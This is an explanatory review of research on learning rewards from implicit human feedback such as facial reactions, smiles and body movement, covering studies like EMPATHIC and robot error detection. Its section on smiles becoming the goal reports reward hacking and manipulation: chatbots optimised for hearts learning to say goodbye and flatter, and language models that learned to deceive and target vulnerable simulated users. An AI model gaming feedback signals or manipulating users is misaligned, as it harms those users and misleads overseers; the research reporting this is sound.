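# Implicit human feedback: reading gaze, faces and body movement, and why these signals differ between people and cultures

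## What implicit feedback is and why it is hard to convert into reward

Implicit human feedback is behaviour that carries information about how a person evaluates an event, although the person does not mean it as an instruction to a machine. Examples include frowning at a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa, nodding, glancing at the clock and stepping backwards. Explicit feedback is deliberate, such as pressing a button, giving a rating, picking the better of two outputs or demonstrating the task. Researchers in human-robot interaction and machine learning study implicit feedback because people produce a great deal of it without being asked, and a machine that read it correctly could use it to learn what its user wants.

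Implicit feedback can come from the face, eyes, body and brain. On the face, researchers often record action units, which are visible movements of one muscle or muscle group, such as the pull at the corners of the lips in a smile. They record these movements without naming an emotion. Eye trackers log the number and length of fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot. Body signals include nods, changes of posture, head scratching and ordinary actions. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, gave the example of a person who takes an object from a robot and moves it aside, which suggests that the robot handed over the wrong thing at that moment.

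Implicit feedback is not always easy to distinguish from explicit feedback, because the difference depends on the person's intention, which a camera does not record. "Good job, robot" is explicit, but a sarcastic tone can reverse its meaning. A person who knows that a machine adapts to faces can also frown deliberately to steer it, which makes the frown explicit feedback.

### Rewards, policies and the price of free signals

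A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the person. For a robot that helps someone make pizza, it might give +1 for handing over the dough at the right time, −1 for chopping the peppers before the cook is ready, and 0 for standing still. A policy gives the probability that the robot will take each action in a given situation. Reinforcement learning methods search for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

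The search needs a reward function, and in a home kitchen nobody has written one down. Some cooks want the cheese on top and others want it under the vegetables. Some wash up as they go. The robot has to learn these preferences from the cook, but people give little explicit feedback. Candon ran an experiment in which people played a cooperative version of the arcade game Space Invaders next to a small humanoid robot and could tell it whether its help was good or bad. They usually didn't, because they were busy playing. *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback* (Candon, 2024) describes a cook who frowns when the robot starts on the peppers too early and looks towards the "bad" button, but doesn't press it because the mistake was small. A robot that learns only from the button would learn nothing from the frown or the glance.

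Implicit feedback is attractive mainly because people give it without effort, as the cook did by frowning. But a frown is less precise than a press of the "bad" button, because its meaning has to be inferred. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, expect implicit feedback to carry less information than explicit feedback over the same length of time, and to be harder to interpret. It is also sparse, because people keep a neutral face most of the time and only a few frames of a video show any reaction to the robot.

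### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of choices made in sequence. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the problem they call learning from implicit human feedback, the reward function is the person's and is hidden from the machine. The machine receives observations of the person, such as video frames of a face, which are not synchronized with its actions. Its goal is still to collect as much reward as possible under the hidden function.

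An observation model connects what the machine records to what the person wants. It gives the probability of each reaction, given what happened and the person's reward function. A machine that had the correct observation model could reason backwards with Bayes' rule. Write *h* for what happened, *x* for the reaction, and *R* for a candidate reward function:

P(*R* | *x*, *h*) ∝ P(*x* | *h*, *R*) × P(*R*)

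The last term is the probability of *R* before the reaction. The update shifts probability toward candidates that made the observed reaction more likely. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows the middle term, the observation model.

Researchers therefore often train a reaction mapping, a learned function that estimates reward or preference directly from recorded reactions. Cui and colleagues did this with facial reactions. A reaction mapping still depends on regularities in how people react, but these are harder to inspect once a neural network has learned them. The formal definition also allows reactions to depend on anything in the situation that influences them, including the person's changing expectations of the machine. This is surely the right definition, but it means that much of what determines a reaction does not appear on camera.

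### Smiles of delight and smiles of frustration

People can make the same expression whether they like or dislike something. The best-known demonstration is Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. They first asked 15 employees of a large company to describe a frustrating and a delightful memory to an on-screen avatar, and encouraged them to show the feeling in their face and voice. They then recruited 27 graduate students for what they said was a usability test of a web form.

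The researchers had rigged the form. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to a made-up statistic that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form rejected the date, and on the next attempt it rejected the "About Me" text for being too short. The researchers had disabled copying, so students couldn't carry text over between attempts. Then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters, rejected every answer. The program next asked the students to look at the camera and explain why they, unlike most people, had failed to finish on time. After that they watched a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and told a funny story of their own. At the end they rated how frustrated and how delighted they had been.

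About 90% of the people who were actually frustrated smiled, compared with about 10% of those who acted out frustration. Five standard classifiers used face and voice to label clips as frustration, delight or neutral. They averaged 82% accuracy on the acted clips and 42% on the natural clips, where always guessing the most common class would have scored 38%.

In the observation model, the probability of a smile was around 0.9 under frustration and also very high under delight, so a smile alone was almost no help in telling them apart. An interpreter trained on the actors would have learned that frustrated people don't smile, a rule that would have failed on nearly everyone in the second group.

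Some of the lost information was in the timing. The researchers cut 34 silent clips of smiles from the recordings, 20 from the form and 14 from the baby video, and asked ten people to label them. The labellers got 84% of the delighted smiles right but only 54% of the frustrated ones, below the 59% that the researchers count as chance because that was the share of frustrated clips. A classifier that followed the strength of the smile second by second reached 92% overall and identified every frustrated smile. Delighted smiles lasted longer, nearly 14 seconds on average against about 7.5, and in some participants they built up gradually.

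The 92% should be read with caution, and Hoque and colleagues themselves warn that their procedure may overstate the classifier's performance. There were more clips than participants, and the test held out one clip at a time, so another smile from the same person could remain in the training data. This was therefore not an unseen-person test, an evaluation on people who contributed no training data. Their plots of single participants also show that the patterns varied from person to person. Some people smiled far more strongly when delighted. Others began their complaint about the form with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again. One person's smiles looked much the same in both conditions. Averaging across the group hid these differences. The participants were also all students at one very selective university, who may have learned to smile through setbacks.

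The researchers could sort the smiles only because they had created the frustrating situation themselves and had asked the participants how they felt. Such outside information is a reference label, which establishes whether an event was good or bad for the person and therefore what their reaction meant.

### When, at what, and by whom

Even if a smile had only one meaning, the machine would still have to work out which event prompted it. People react after varying delays, and they also react early when they see something coming. In the recordings by Cui and colleagues, reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. If a robot takes one action per second, a reaction could be to any of about six actions. Some spontaneous movements also last less than half a second, and software trained on posed or exaggerated faces can easily miss them.

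The reaction may also have nothing to do with the machine. In an online version of the Space Invaders study, one player suddenly looked confused and upset because an alien had hit her ship and she had lost a life for the first time. A system that treated her expression as feedback on her computer-controlled partner would have penalized whatever the partner had just done. Candon could identify the cause only by looking at the game alongside the player's face, and has since moved from using implicit feedback alone to combining it with explicit feedback. Laboratory studies often reduce the problem by giving people nothing to do except watch the robot. At home, people are busy with other tasks, such as cooking, and most of their facial expressions will not be about the robot.

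Implicit feedback also differs between people. Candon describes reactions as highly individual and as varying with the setting and the culture. Even a click, a much simpler signal, does not mean the same thing from everyone. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022), a paper on recommender systems, cites one study in which readers clicked on news articles that they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users' click rate was more than three times that of younger users.

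### Two people and one smile

A small calculation shows how badly a system can misread one person's reactions when it uses an observation model of someone else. Person A smiles after 60% of good events and 10% of bad ones. Person B smiles after 30% of good events and 45% of bad ones, perhaps to smooth over awkward moments. Before any reaction, good and bad events are equally likely.

Suppose B smiles once. On B's own rates, the chance that the event was good is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. An interpreter built on A's rates computes 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. If the same event is repeated and B smiles each time, every smile multiplies the odds of "good" by 6 under A's rates and by two thirds under B's, assuming the smiles are independent given the event.

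| Smiles from B in a row | Chance of "good" on B's rates | Chance of "good" on A's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 86% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% |
| 3 | 23% | over 99% |

The extra data has made the wrong model more confident. Three smiles in a row is an unusual run for B, but the problem also appears in a typical one. Suppose a bad event happens 20 times and B smiles 9 times, exactly the expected number. The 11 straight faces count against "good" on A's rates, but those rates still put the odds at about 1,350 to 1 that the event is good. B's own rates put the chance of "good" at 27%. The correct model is still uncertain after 20 events because B's smiles are weak evidence.

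Work on inferring rewards from people's choices has reached similar results. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that small, adversarially chosen errors in the model of a person can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so better models of people do help. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares, in simulations, inference that uses the correct model of an irrational person with inference that assumes a roughly rational one. The wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality. By the same logic, B's feedback is weak but usable for an interpreter that has B's rates. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are mistaken about which options a person had. In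 the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst possible one and moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward, which is close to what A's model does with B's smiles.

### Why reactions cannot fix their own meaning

Someone measured the smile rates of A and B by counting smiles after events already known to be good or bad. Without knowing which events were good or bad, the problem would be unsolvable rather than just difficult.

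Suppose a household robot can put a mug to the left or right of the kettle. Person C wants it on the left, and smiles 60% of the time when pleased and 10% of the time when displeased. Person D wants it on the right, and smiles 10% of the time when pleased and 60% of the time when displeased. Both therefore smile after 60% of left placements and 10% of right placements. The robot should do opposite things for C and D, but it can't tell from their smiles which person it is serving, however much video it records, because more video only makes its estimates of these two rates more precise.

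*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the general argument for actions. It splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases. A planner that pursues a reward function and a planner that works against the negative of that function choose exactly the same actions. So does a person who wants nothing and just happens to act that way. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together, and making both parts negative adds very little to that length. The reversed explanation is therefore about as simple as the sensible one, and the explanation in which the person wants nothing is even simpler.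 This part of the argument is semi-formal because it assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, but the mug example doesn't require an unusual one. The same argument applies to smiles if the observation model takes the planner's place.

Choosing between interpretations that fit the recordings equally well requires outside information, which a reference label supplies directly. Engineers usually get these labels from a calibration session, often a tedious one, in which they tell the user what to intend. Grizou (2019), in *The Open Vault Challenge*, describes this practice as a way around a chicken-and-egg problem, since a machine must decode users' signals to infer what they want, but training the decoder requires already knowing what they wanted. Candon proposes a lighter version, in which occasional explicit feedback helps the machine interpret implicit feedback.

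The alternative is to assume something about the task or the person. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, avoid calibration by using the structure of the task. Their users judge the machine's moves deliberately, but the machine isn't told which signal means "correct". In one example, the machine moves around a T-shaped world, and the user wants it to reach the left or the right end of the crossbar. If it moves only along the crossbar, the signals fit either goal equally well, depending on which signal is taken to mean "correct". In the stem of the T, however, going up is correct for either goal. Moves there show which signal means "correct", and moves along the crossbar then show which goal the user has in mind. This works because the machine has a list of possible goals that includes the true one. If the list also included a goal that reversed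 every judgement, so that going up the stem was wrong, the ambiguity would return. Iturrate and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, found the same ambiguity with brain signals and used prior knowledge about the signals' strength to help resolve it.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) relies on a different assumption, that random actions usually fail. Its method looks for a policy and a feedback decoder that together make the policy appear as far above random behaviour as possible. This apparent advantage is the policy's true advantage over random behaviour multiplied by the quality of the decoder. The worst policy paired with a decoder that reads everything backwards therefore also gets a positive score, because both factors are negative. If one of ten options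 is right, random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The best policy is then 90 percentage points better than random and the worst is only 10 points worse, so the correct pairing scores higher. With two options, both differences are 50 points and the two pairings tie.

The same method assumes that feedback depends only on the reward, which rules out having both A and B as users. Maghakian and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting users differ, as long as each one expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the content. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 feedback words, half of the users followed exactly the opposite convention from the other half, and the algorithm separated the two groups cleanly. The algorithm also relied on the assumption that most recommendations get no strong response either way. This was not enough on real data from a recommender system, because strong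 dislike is rare as well, and a version that distinguished only "satisfied" from "not satisfied" sometimes learned to maximise plainly negative feedback. The researchers had to supply a reference label again, by telling the algorithm that certain signals were definitely negative.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to multi-step interactions, such as conversations with a language model. It still requires assumptions that link feedback to reward and treat high and low reward differently, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues state that learning is impossible without them. When every available action draws the same feedback, as when a conversation is stuck on "I don't know", the method also needs the designer to supply the value of that outcome, because the user's reactions cannot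 reveal it.

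## Learning a task from facial reactions: the EMPATHIC experiments

In the EMPATHIC experiments, Cui and colleagues based their reference labels on participants' pay. Participants watched a simulated taxi whose earnings determined how much they were paid, so the researchers knew what each event was worth to the participants without asking. Earlier systems relied on button presses, ratings, or the designer's opinion of what a smile means.

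### Face-based learners before EMPATHIC

In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a simulated gripper, inspired by prosthetic arms, had to choose the grip that its user preferred for each object. When it chose wrongly, the user pressed a button that gave a reward of −5 and sent the gripper back to its starting position. A camera tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the program learned how much future reward to expect from each arrangement of those points. After some training, it could react to the face before the user reached for the button, and it kept switching grips until the user made a "go ahead" expression. In the hardest version, which brought a new object every round, the user pressed the button about 137 times, compared with 624 times for a program without the camera. The results came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had told to make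 simple, repeatable expressions, so these expressions were explicit feedback.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) had no reference label from the person and instead used a fixed table to turn facial expressions into feedback. A classifier assigned an emotion to the face of someone watching a small robot car in a maze. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1. The car learned the maze even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. That figure covers only mistakes in naming the expression. If a person smiled in frustration at a wrong turn, the classifier would correctly label the face happy and the table would turn it into praise. The algorithm also limited the effect of bad feedback by combining the faces with an ordinary reward for reaching the goal and giving the faces less and less weight over time.

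In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used facial reactions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other things stroke by stroke. They used ratings to label expressions as favourable or unfavourable. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Higher ratings went with contentment and amusement (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55), and lower ratings with concentration and sadness (−0.58 and −0.41). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained the model to make drawings expected to produce more of the favourable expressions. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%.

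Users' facial expressions carried usable information, but much of what they showed was unrelated to the quality of the drawings. Users smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own image on the webcam, and one beamed at a scribble. Expressions also drifted during a session, with sadness scores rising as people saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things at the start and at the end.

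The largest of these early studies took place in a science museum in Amsterdam. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had visitors train a character in a version of Super Mario by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. They kept data from 498 trainers. They used each keypress as the reference label for the two seconds of video around it, which gave about 207,000 labelled clips.

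A network then predicted from the face alone which key the person had pressed. Li and colleagues tested it only on people who were not in its training data. It was right 66% of the time for visitors told only to press the keys, and 78% for those also told to use their faces and shown a leaderboard of their friends and relatives, compared with about 50% by chance. The 66% is probably the better guide to spontaneous reactions, though even the visitors in that group were deliberately teaching.

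Li and colleagues considered learning from live faces too difficult in a busy museum, so they replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each keypress with the network's guess. In the group with 78% accuracy, Mario reached a score of around 10, compared with around 20 for perfect guesses. In the other three groups, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. The program also still used the keypresses to determine when to look at the face.

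### Paying people to care about a taxi

EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, people watch a machine perform a task with a known reward function, and a network learns to map their facial reactions to the rewards. In the second, the machine uses that mapping on a task whose reward function it isn't given. People don't have to press a key or rate anything in either stage.

In the training task, Robotaxi, a small yellow bus drove around an eight-by-eight grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. After each session, the experimenters added or removed chips according to the taxi's earnings. At the end, the observer exchanged the chips for a gift card.

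To make observers care, the researchers first had them drive the taxi themselves for practice. Observers also chose which vehicle to lease, not knowing that the choice changed only its appearance. The taxi was designed to drive poorly. It picked passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random as its target, usually kept going until it hit something, and sometimes switched targets on the way. Cui and colleagues suspected that upsetting people's expectations would make them react more.

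The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions "for research purposes", and did not instruct them to teach or to be expressive. This is the clearest difference from earlier systems. Observers who know about the camera may still behave a little differently, but they have no reason to make faces to guide the taxi.

Pay also solves the problem of people wanting different outcomes, as when one person wants the mug on the left and another wants it on the right. Both would want the taxi to find passengers, because both would get the money. Pay works less well for anything people care about besides money. If someone laughs because they enjoy watching the taxi crash, the pay label still marks the laugh as a reaction to a loss, which is correct about the payout but leaves out the person's enjoyment. Pay can also label only events that the experimenter can attach a price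 to. Paying people to prefer crispy cheese on their pizza, for example, would not show a researcher what they actually like.

### How much people could read from the faces

Before training a network, Cui and colleagues checked whether people could use the recordings to rank the three kinds of object by reward. Six authors each watched part of one session from all 17 observers. They saw the observer's face beside the game, but coloured squares hid what the objects were.

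EMPATHIC scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Three objects form three pairs, so a ranking with one pair wrong scores 1/3.

The six authors averaged 0.209, or about 60% of the pairs right. The best scored 0.569 (about 78% of pairs), which was the only result clearly better than chance after correcting for testing six people. The worst scored −0.176. Most did not do much better than guessing, even though they were researchers with a strong interest in the problem and studied one face at a time. Cui and colleagues reasonably took the best score as a sign that the faces contained the information and that people differ in how well they can extract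 it.

Two authors also marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the videos, without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. Smiles were common but had no strong link to either, so the table that Arakawa and colleagues used would have failed here. Faces looked much the same after a $1 loss as after a $5 loss.

### From video to a probability for each reward

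The network received measurements of the face instead of raw video. OpenFace 2.0, an open-source toolkit, processed 30 images per second and estimated which action units were active, how strongly, and where the head was pointing. Nods and head shakes are repeated movements, so the researchers subtracted a running average from the head's position and angle and then applied a Fourier transform, which measures how much of a movement occurs at each frequency. They merged neighbouring images by keeping the highest value of each measurement, because averaging could hide a brief frown.

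A reaction usually comes after its cause, so the network needed images from after the event. Cui and colleagues tried windows of different lengths, some of which also included images from before the event. The best window covered the moment of the event and the next 12 merged frames, but no earlier ones. The system's output is therefore always delayed, and the anticipatory reactions in the recordings were of little use, at least to this network.

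The network compressed the action units into 64 numbers and the head movements into 32, joined them, and passed them through several more layers. It returned a probability for each of the three possible rewards (+6, −1 and −5). Cui and colleagues gave the network no information about the game so that they could later use the same mapping on a different task.

Training minimised a loss with three parts:

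loss = −log *p*(correct reward) − 2 log *p*(correct sign) + squared error in the predicted gestures

The first part is small when the network gives the correct reward a high probability. It treats all wrong answers alike, so the second part adds a penalty for confusing good with bad. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the network gives the correct reward, −5, a probability of 0.3. If it gives −1 a probability of 0.6, it has still put 0.9 on a bad event, and the second part adds only about 0.2. If it gives the 0.6 to +6 instead, the second part adds about 1.8.

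The third part made the network predict the smiles, frowns and nods that two authors had marked by hand, which gave it more to learn from in a very small dataset. The researchers also tried predicting other things, including whether each action was the best available and how surprising it was, but the network memorised its training examples and did no better on new ones than a constant guess. They suspect this happened because neighbouring moments have nearly identical video but can have different labels. Pickups and crashes are usually separated in time, so the successful version learned only from moments when something had clearly happened.

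### From many reactions to one reward ranking

A single reaction gives little information, so the taxi combines reactions using Bayes' rule. The three rewards can be assigned to the three kinds of object in six ways, and the taxi starts by giving each assignment the same probability. Whenever it hits an object, it multiplies each assignment's probability by the network's probability for the reward that object would have under that assignment. It then rescales the six results to add up to 1.

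In an example with invented numbers, the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network uses the observer's face to assign probabilities of 0.20 to +6, 0.45 to −1 and 0.35 to −5. The taxi then picks up a passenger, and the network assigns the same three values probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | Probability after both reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 | 32% |
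| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175 | 25% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 | 15% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.090 | 13% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 9% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 | 6% |

The chance that passengers are the valuable objects has risen from 33% to 58% after two fairly vague readings. The taxi then drives as if the most likely assignment were true, and keeps updating the probabilities.

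The multiplication is correct only if the three rewards are about equally common in the training data. They probably were, because the taxi chased all three kinds of object equally often. The method also treats every reaction as a separate piece of evidence, so if the network regularly misreads a person's face, the errors accumulate, as they did with person B's smiles.

Cui and colleagues tested how much the starting belief matters by running the update on recorded reactions from six different ones. The update recovered the true ranking in four cases. The hardest case was a starting belief that gave 90% probability to a ranking with roadblocks and parked cars swapped, which makes sense given how similar people's faces were after those two events.

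### The three tests

Each of the 17 observers watched three sessions, and the researchers held out one session per person for testing. On these sessions, the mapping ranked the rewards better than chance. If the faces carried no information, a result this strong would occur about 0.24% of the time (p = 0.0024). For a version trained without the hand-marked gestures, the figure was about 2% (p = 0.0207). This was a within-person test, since the network had trained on the same people watching the same game in their other sessions.

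The network's results varied between observers, which the average does not show. When Cui and colleagues ran the network on the sessions that the six authors had watched, it mostly did well on the people the authors had found easy to read and badly on those they had found hard. This suggests that some people showed little that was useful, and that a better network would not help much with them. A robot would need another signal from these people, or an explicit answer.

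Only the live test used new people. Because the pandemic prevented normal laboratory work, ten of the researchers' friends watched the taxi at home while it learned from their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one driving randomly. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to a ranking that leads to optimal behaviour. Only the two rankings that put passengers first, out of six, do this, so random guessing would be right in about three sessions out of ten, and in seven or more only about 2% of the time. This is encouraging for such a small test, but the taxi's confidence was high in only three sessions.

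These ten people were unpaid and had no practice drive. Cui and colleagues think this made the results worse, and they may well be right, because people with no money at stake have less reason to react. Without payment there was also no reference label, so the researchers had to assume that their friends wanted the taxi to collect passengers. Friends may also be unusually willing to watch closely. Random driving is also an easy baseline to beat. A taxi that picks one of the six rankings at random and follows it would have been a fairer comparison, because it would at least drive towards something.

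The last test used a robot arm that sorted objects from a table into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers earned $2 for each can it recycled and lost $1 for anything else. Each watched seven of eight prepared movements. The researchers kept the mapping from the taxi game but simplified its output to "positive" or "negative", then averaged this over each movement and over all observers. The resulting ranking of the movements agreed fairly well with the true one (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034).

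Any transfer from a cartoon taxi to a real robot arm is impressive. But the faces belonged to people in the training data, and the 0.70 comes from pooling the reactions of 14 people. A robot at home would usually have only one person's reactions to use.

All three tests therefore support the modest claim that faces contain some information about reward, and that a network can extract it from people who are paying attention. The observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to react to. The tests compared the network only with random guessing or random driving, so they don't show that it does better than a simple rule such as counting nods and frowns. The results from the ten friends are weak evidence that it works for strangers. The museum study by Li and colleagues provides much stronger evidence on that point, although its participants were teaching on purpose.

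Cui and colleagues expected a general mapping to be useful and a mapping trained for a specific person or task to work better, but they did not test this. The 17 observers were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20. The researchers warn that a mapping may work better for some populations than for others, depending on who was in the training data, and suggest that personalised training could protect people who are underrepresented in it. They also warn against treating the output as a fact about someone's character, and against using such a system to study people's reactions to advertising or political messages without their consent.

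The later paper *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of facial reactions. In a simulation, a robot arm that learned from decoded brain responses to carry objects around obstacles did about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-written reward.

### When the smile becomes the goal

EMPATHIC uses facial reactions as evidence about the reward, and the taxi then pursues that reward. A simpler method, which Jaques and colleagues used for sketches, is to reward the machine for the pleased face itself. But a machine can make people smile without doing its task well. Suppose people smile after 60% of a serving robot's successful deliveries and 80% of the times it drops the plates. If smiles are its reward, it will learn to drop the plates. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score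 without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Treating the smile as evidence avoids this problem only if the observation model accounts for people also smiling at funny accidents. A mapping trained only on reactions to deliveries would classify the laughter as approval, and the robot would still drop the plates.

In the sketching study, this risk didn't undermine the result, since people also preferred the new drawings when asked. But the model seems to have learned that people smile more at cats with large, smiling faces, which is useful for drawing cats but a bad general rule for pleasing people. Jaques and colleagues argue that an AI motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. This holds only as long as what satisfies people is also in their interests, and a system that gets better at producing satisfied faces will find the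 cases where it isn't.

In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) recorded 33 people looking at 2,827 AI-generated images made from their own descriptions. The smile movement had a correlation of only 0.08 with how highly people rated an image, and 0.14 with how extreme the rating was in either direction. The movement was also stronger for images that people called amusing or surprising, so an image generator trained to make people smile might learn to make jokes and strange mistakes. Lowered eyebrows were a better signal, but their correlation of −0.18 with the rating was still weak.

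The clearest recent evidence comes from chatbots, whose operators can collect reactions from huge numbers of people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at Meta partly to get "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. They call the hearts implicit feedback, but tapping one is a deliberate evaluation, so a heart is closer to explicit feedback and should, if anything, be easier to interpret than a smile.

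The researchers first trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that they had not optimised for hearts, the model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. They then added the model's predictions to the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots with real users.

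| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. So the model learned to say goodbye. In one example it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users did give more hearts, as predicted, but more hearts no longer meant better answers. The high correlation came from chatbots that had not been trained to get hearts, so it could not reveal this problem.

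*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems from another production system. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, which is implicit feedback in the strict sense, or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' usual measure of quality, but they found them unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Thumbs also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The share of positive reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score well by recognising the activity. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

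A system that reads faces would probably have the same problems. A cheerful person is still cheerful when the robot makes a mistake, and people may smile at the end of a task because it is over.

Optimisation can also exploit differences between people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good reactions. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the harm. Real users may be harder to tell apart, but a camera would give a model more information about them.

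The remedies so far limit the reaction's influence. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, although the goodbyes had already become more common. They suggest counting hearts only for replies that also score high on helpfulness. *CharacterFlywheel* stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward and instead uses them as one of several scores for choosing among replies the model has already written.

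## Detecting robot errors from people's reactions

EMPATHIC was designed to estimate how much each event was worth to the person watching. Many researchers have tried the narrower task of deciding from people's reactions alone whether a robot has just made a mistake. A robot with this ability could stop, apologise or ask for help before its user had to complain. Engineers can write error detectors for particular jobs. A program that checks whether a gripper is holding a cup can't detect a misheard order, but a user's puzzled face might reveal either mistake.

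Error-detection studies use the error itself as the reference label. Researchers either stage a mistake, so they know when it happens, or show people videos of robots and humans failing. They don't need to collect ratings or tie participants' pay to results. But they learn less from this label about what the person wants, because some mistakes are harmless or funny, and people sometimes object to things a robot does exactly as designed.

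### A coffee robot in a university hallway

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, had a robot arm make coffee in a university building for about three weeks. People ordered on a touch screen and watched the arm insert a capsule, place a cup, brew the coffee and deliver it, with no experimenter present. The researchers had programmed four errors, which occurred at random and at most once per coffee. The arm could leave out the capsule or the cup, fail to press the button, or fail to pick up the finished drink. It then corrected the error so that people got what they had paid for. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it did not correct.

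The study covers 49 people and 39 completed interactions, 13 of them with groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors in 25 of the interactions, and people reacted to 42 of them. Most often they smiled, talked, leaned in for a better look or tried to help the robot with their hands. Some laughed, grimaced or froze.

The count may be slightly too high, because the two coders watched the robot and the people together and so knew that an error had occurred when they looked for a reaction. They also allowed for slow reactions. The first visible sign came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error could first have been noticed, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. Such a large spread means that a few very long delays pulled up the average, and the typical reaction was probably much quicker. Even so, the delays were much longer than in the EMPATHIC recordings, where reactions began within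 about four seconds, perhaps because people waiting for coffee can look at their phones.

### Why a reaction does not establish an error

People in the hallway showed many of the same signals when nothing had gone wrong.

| Signal | Errors followed by it (of 43) | Interactions with it outside errors (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot physically | 44% | 0% |
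| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Gesturing with the hands | 30% | 38% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The denominator is the number of errors in the first column and the number of whole interactions in the second. The initial reaction to an error lasted about nine and a half seconds, while interactions lasted nearly five and a half minutes on average, which gave people much more time to smile. People very probably smiled more per minute just after an error than at other times.

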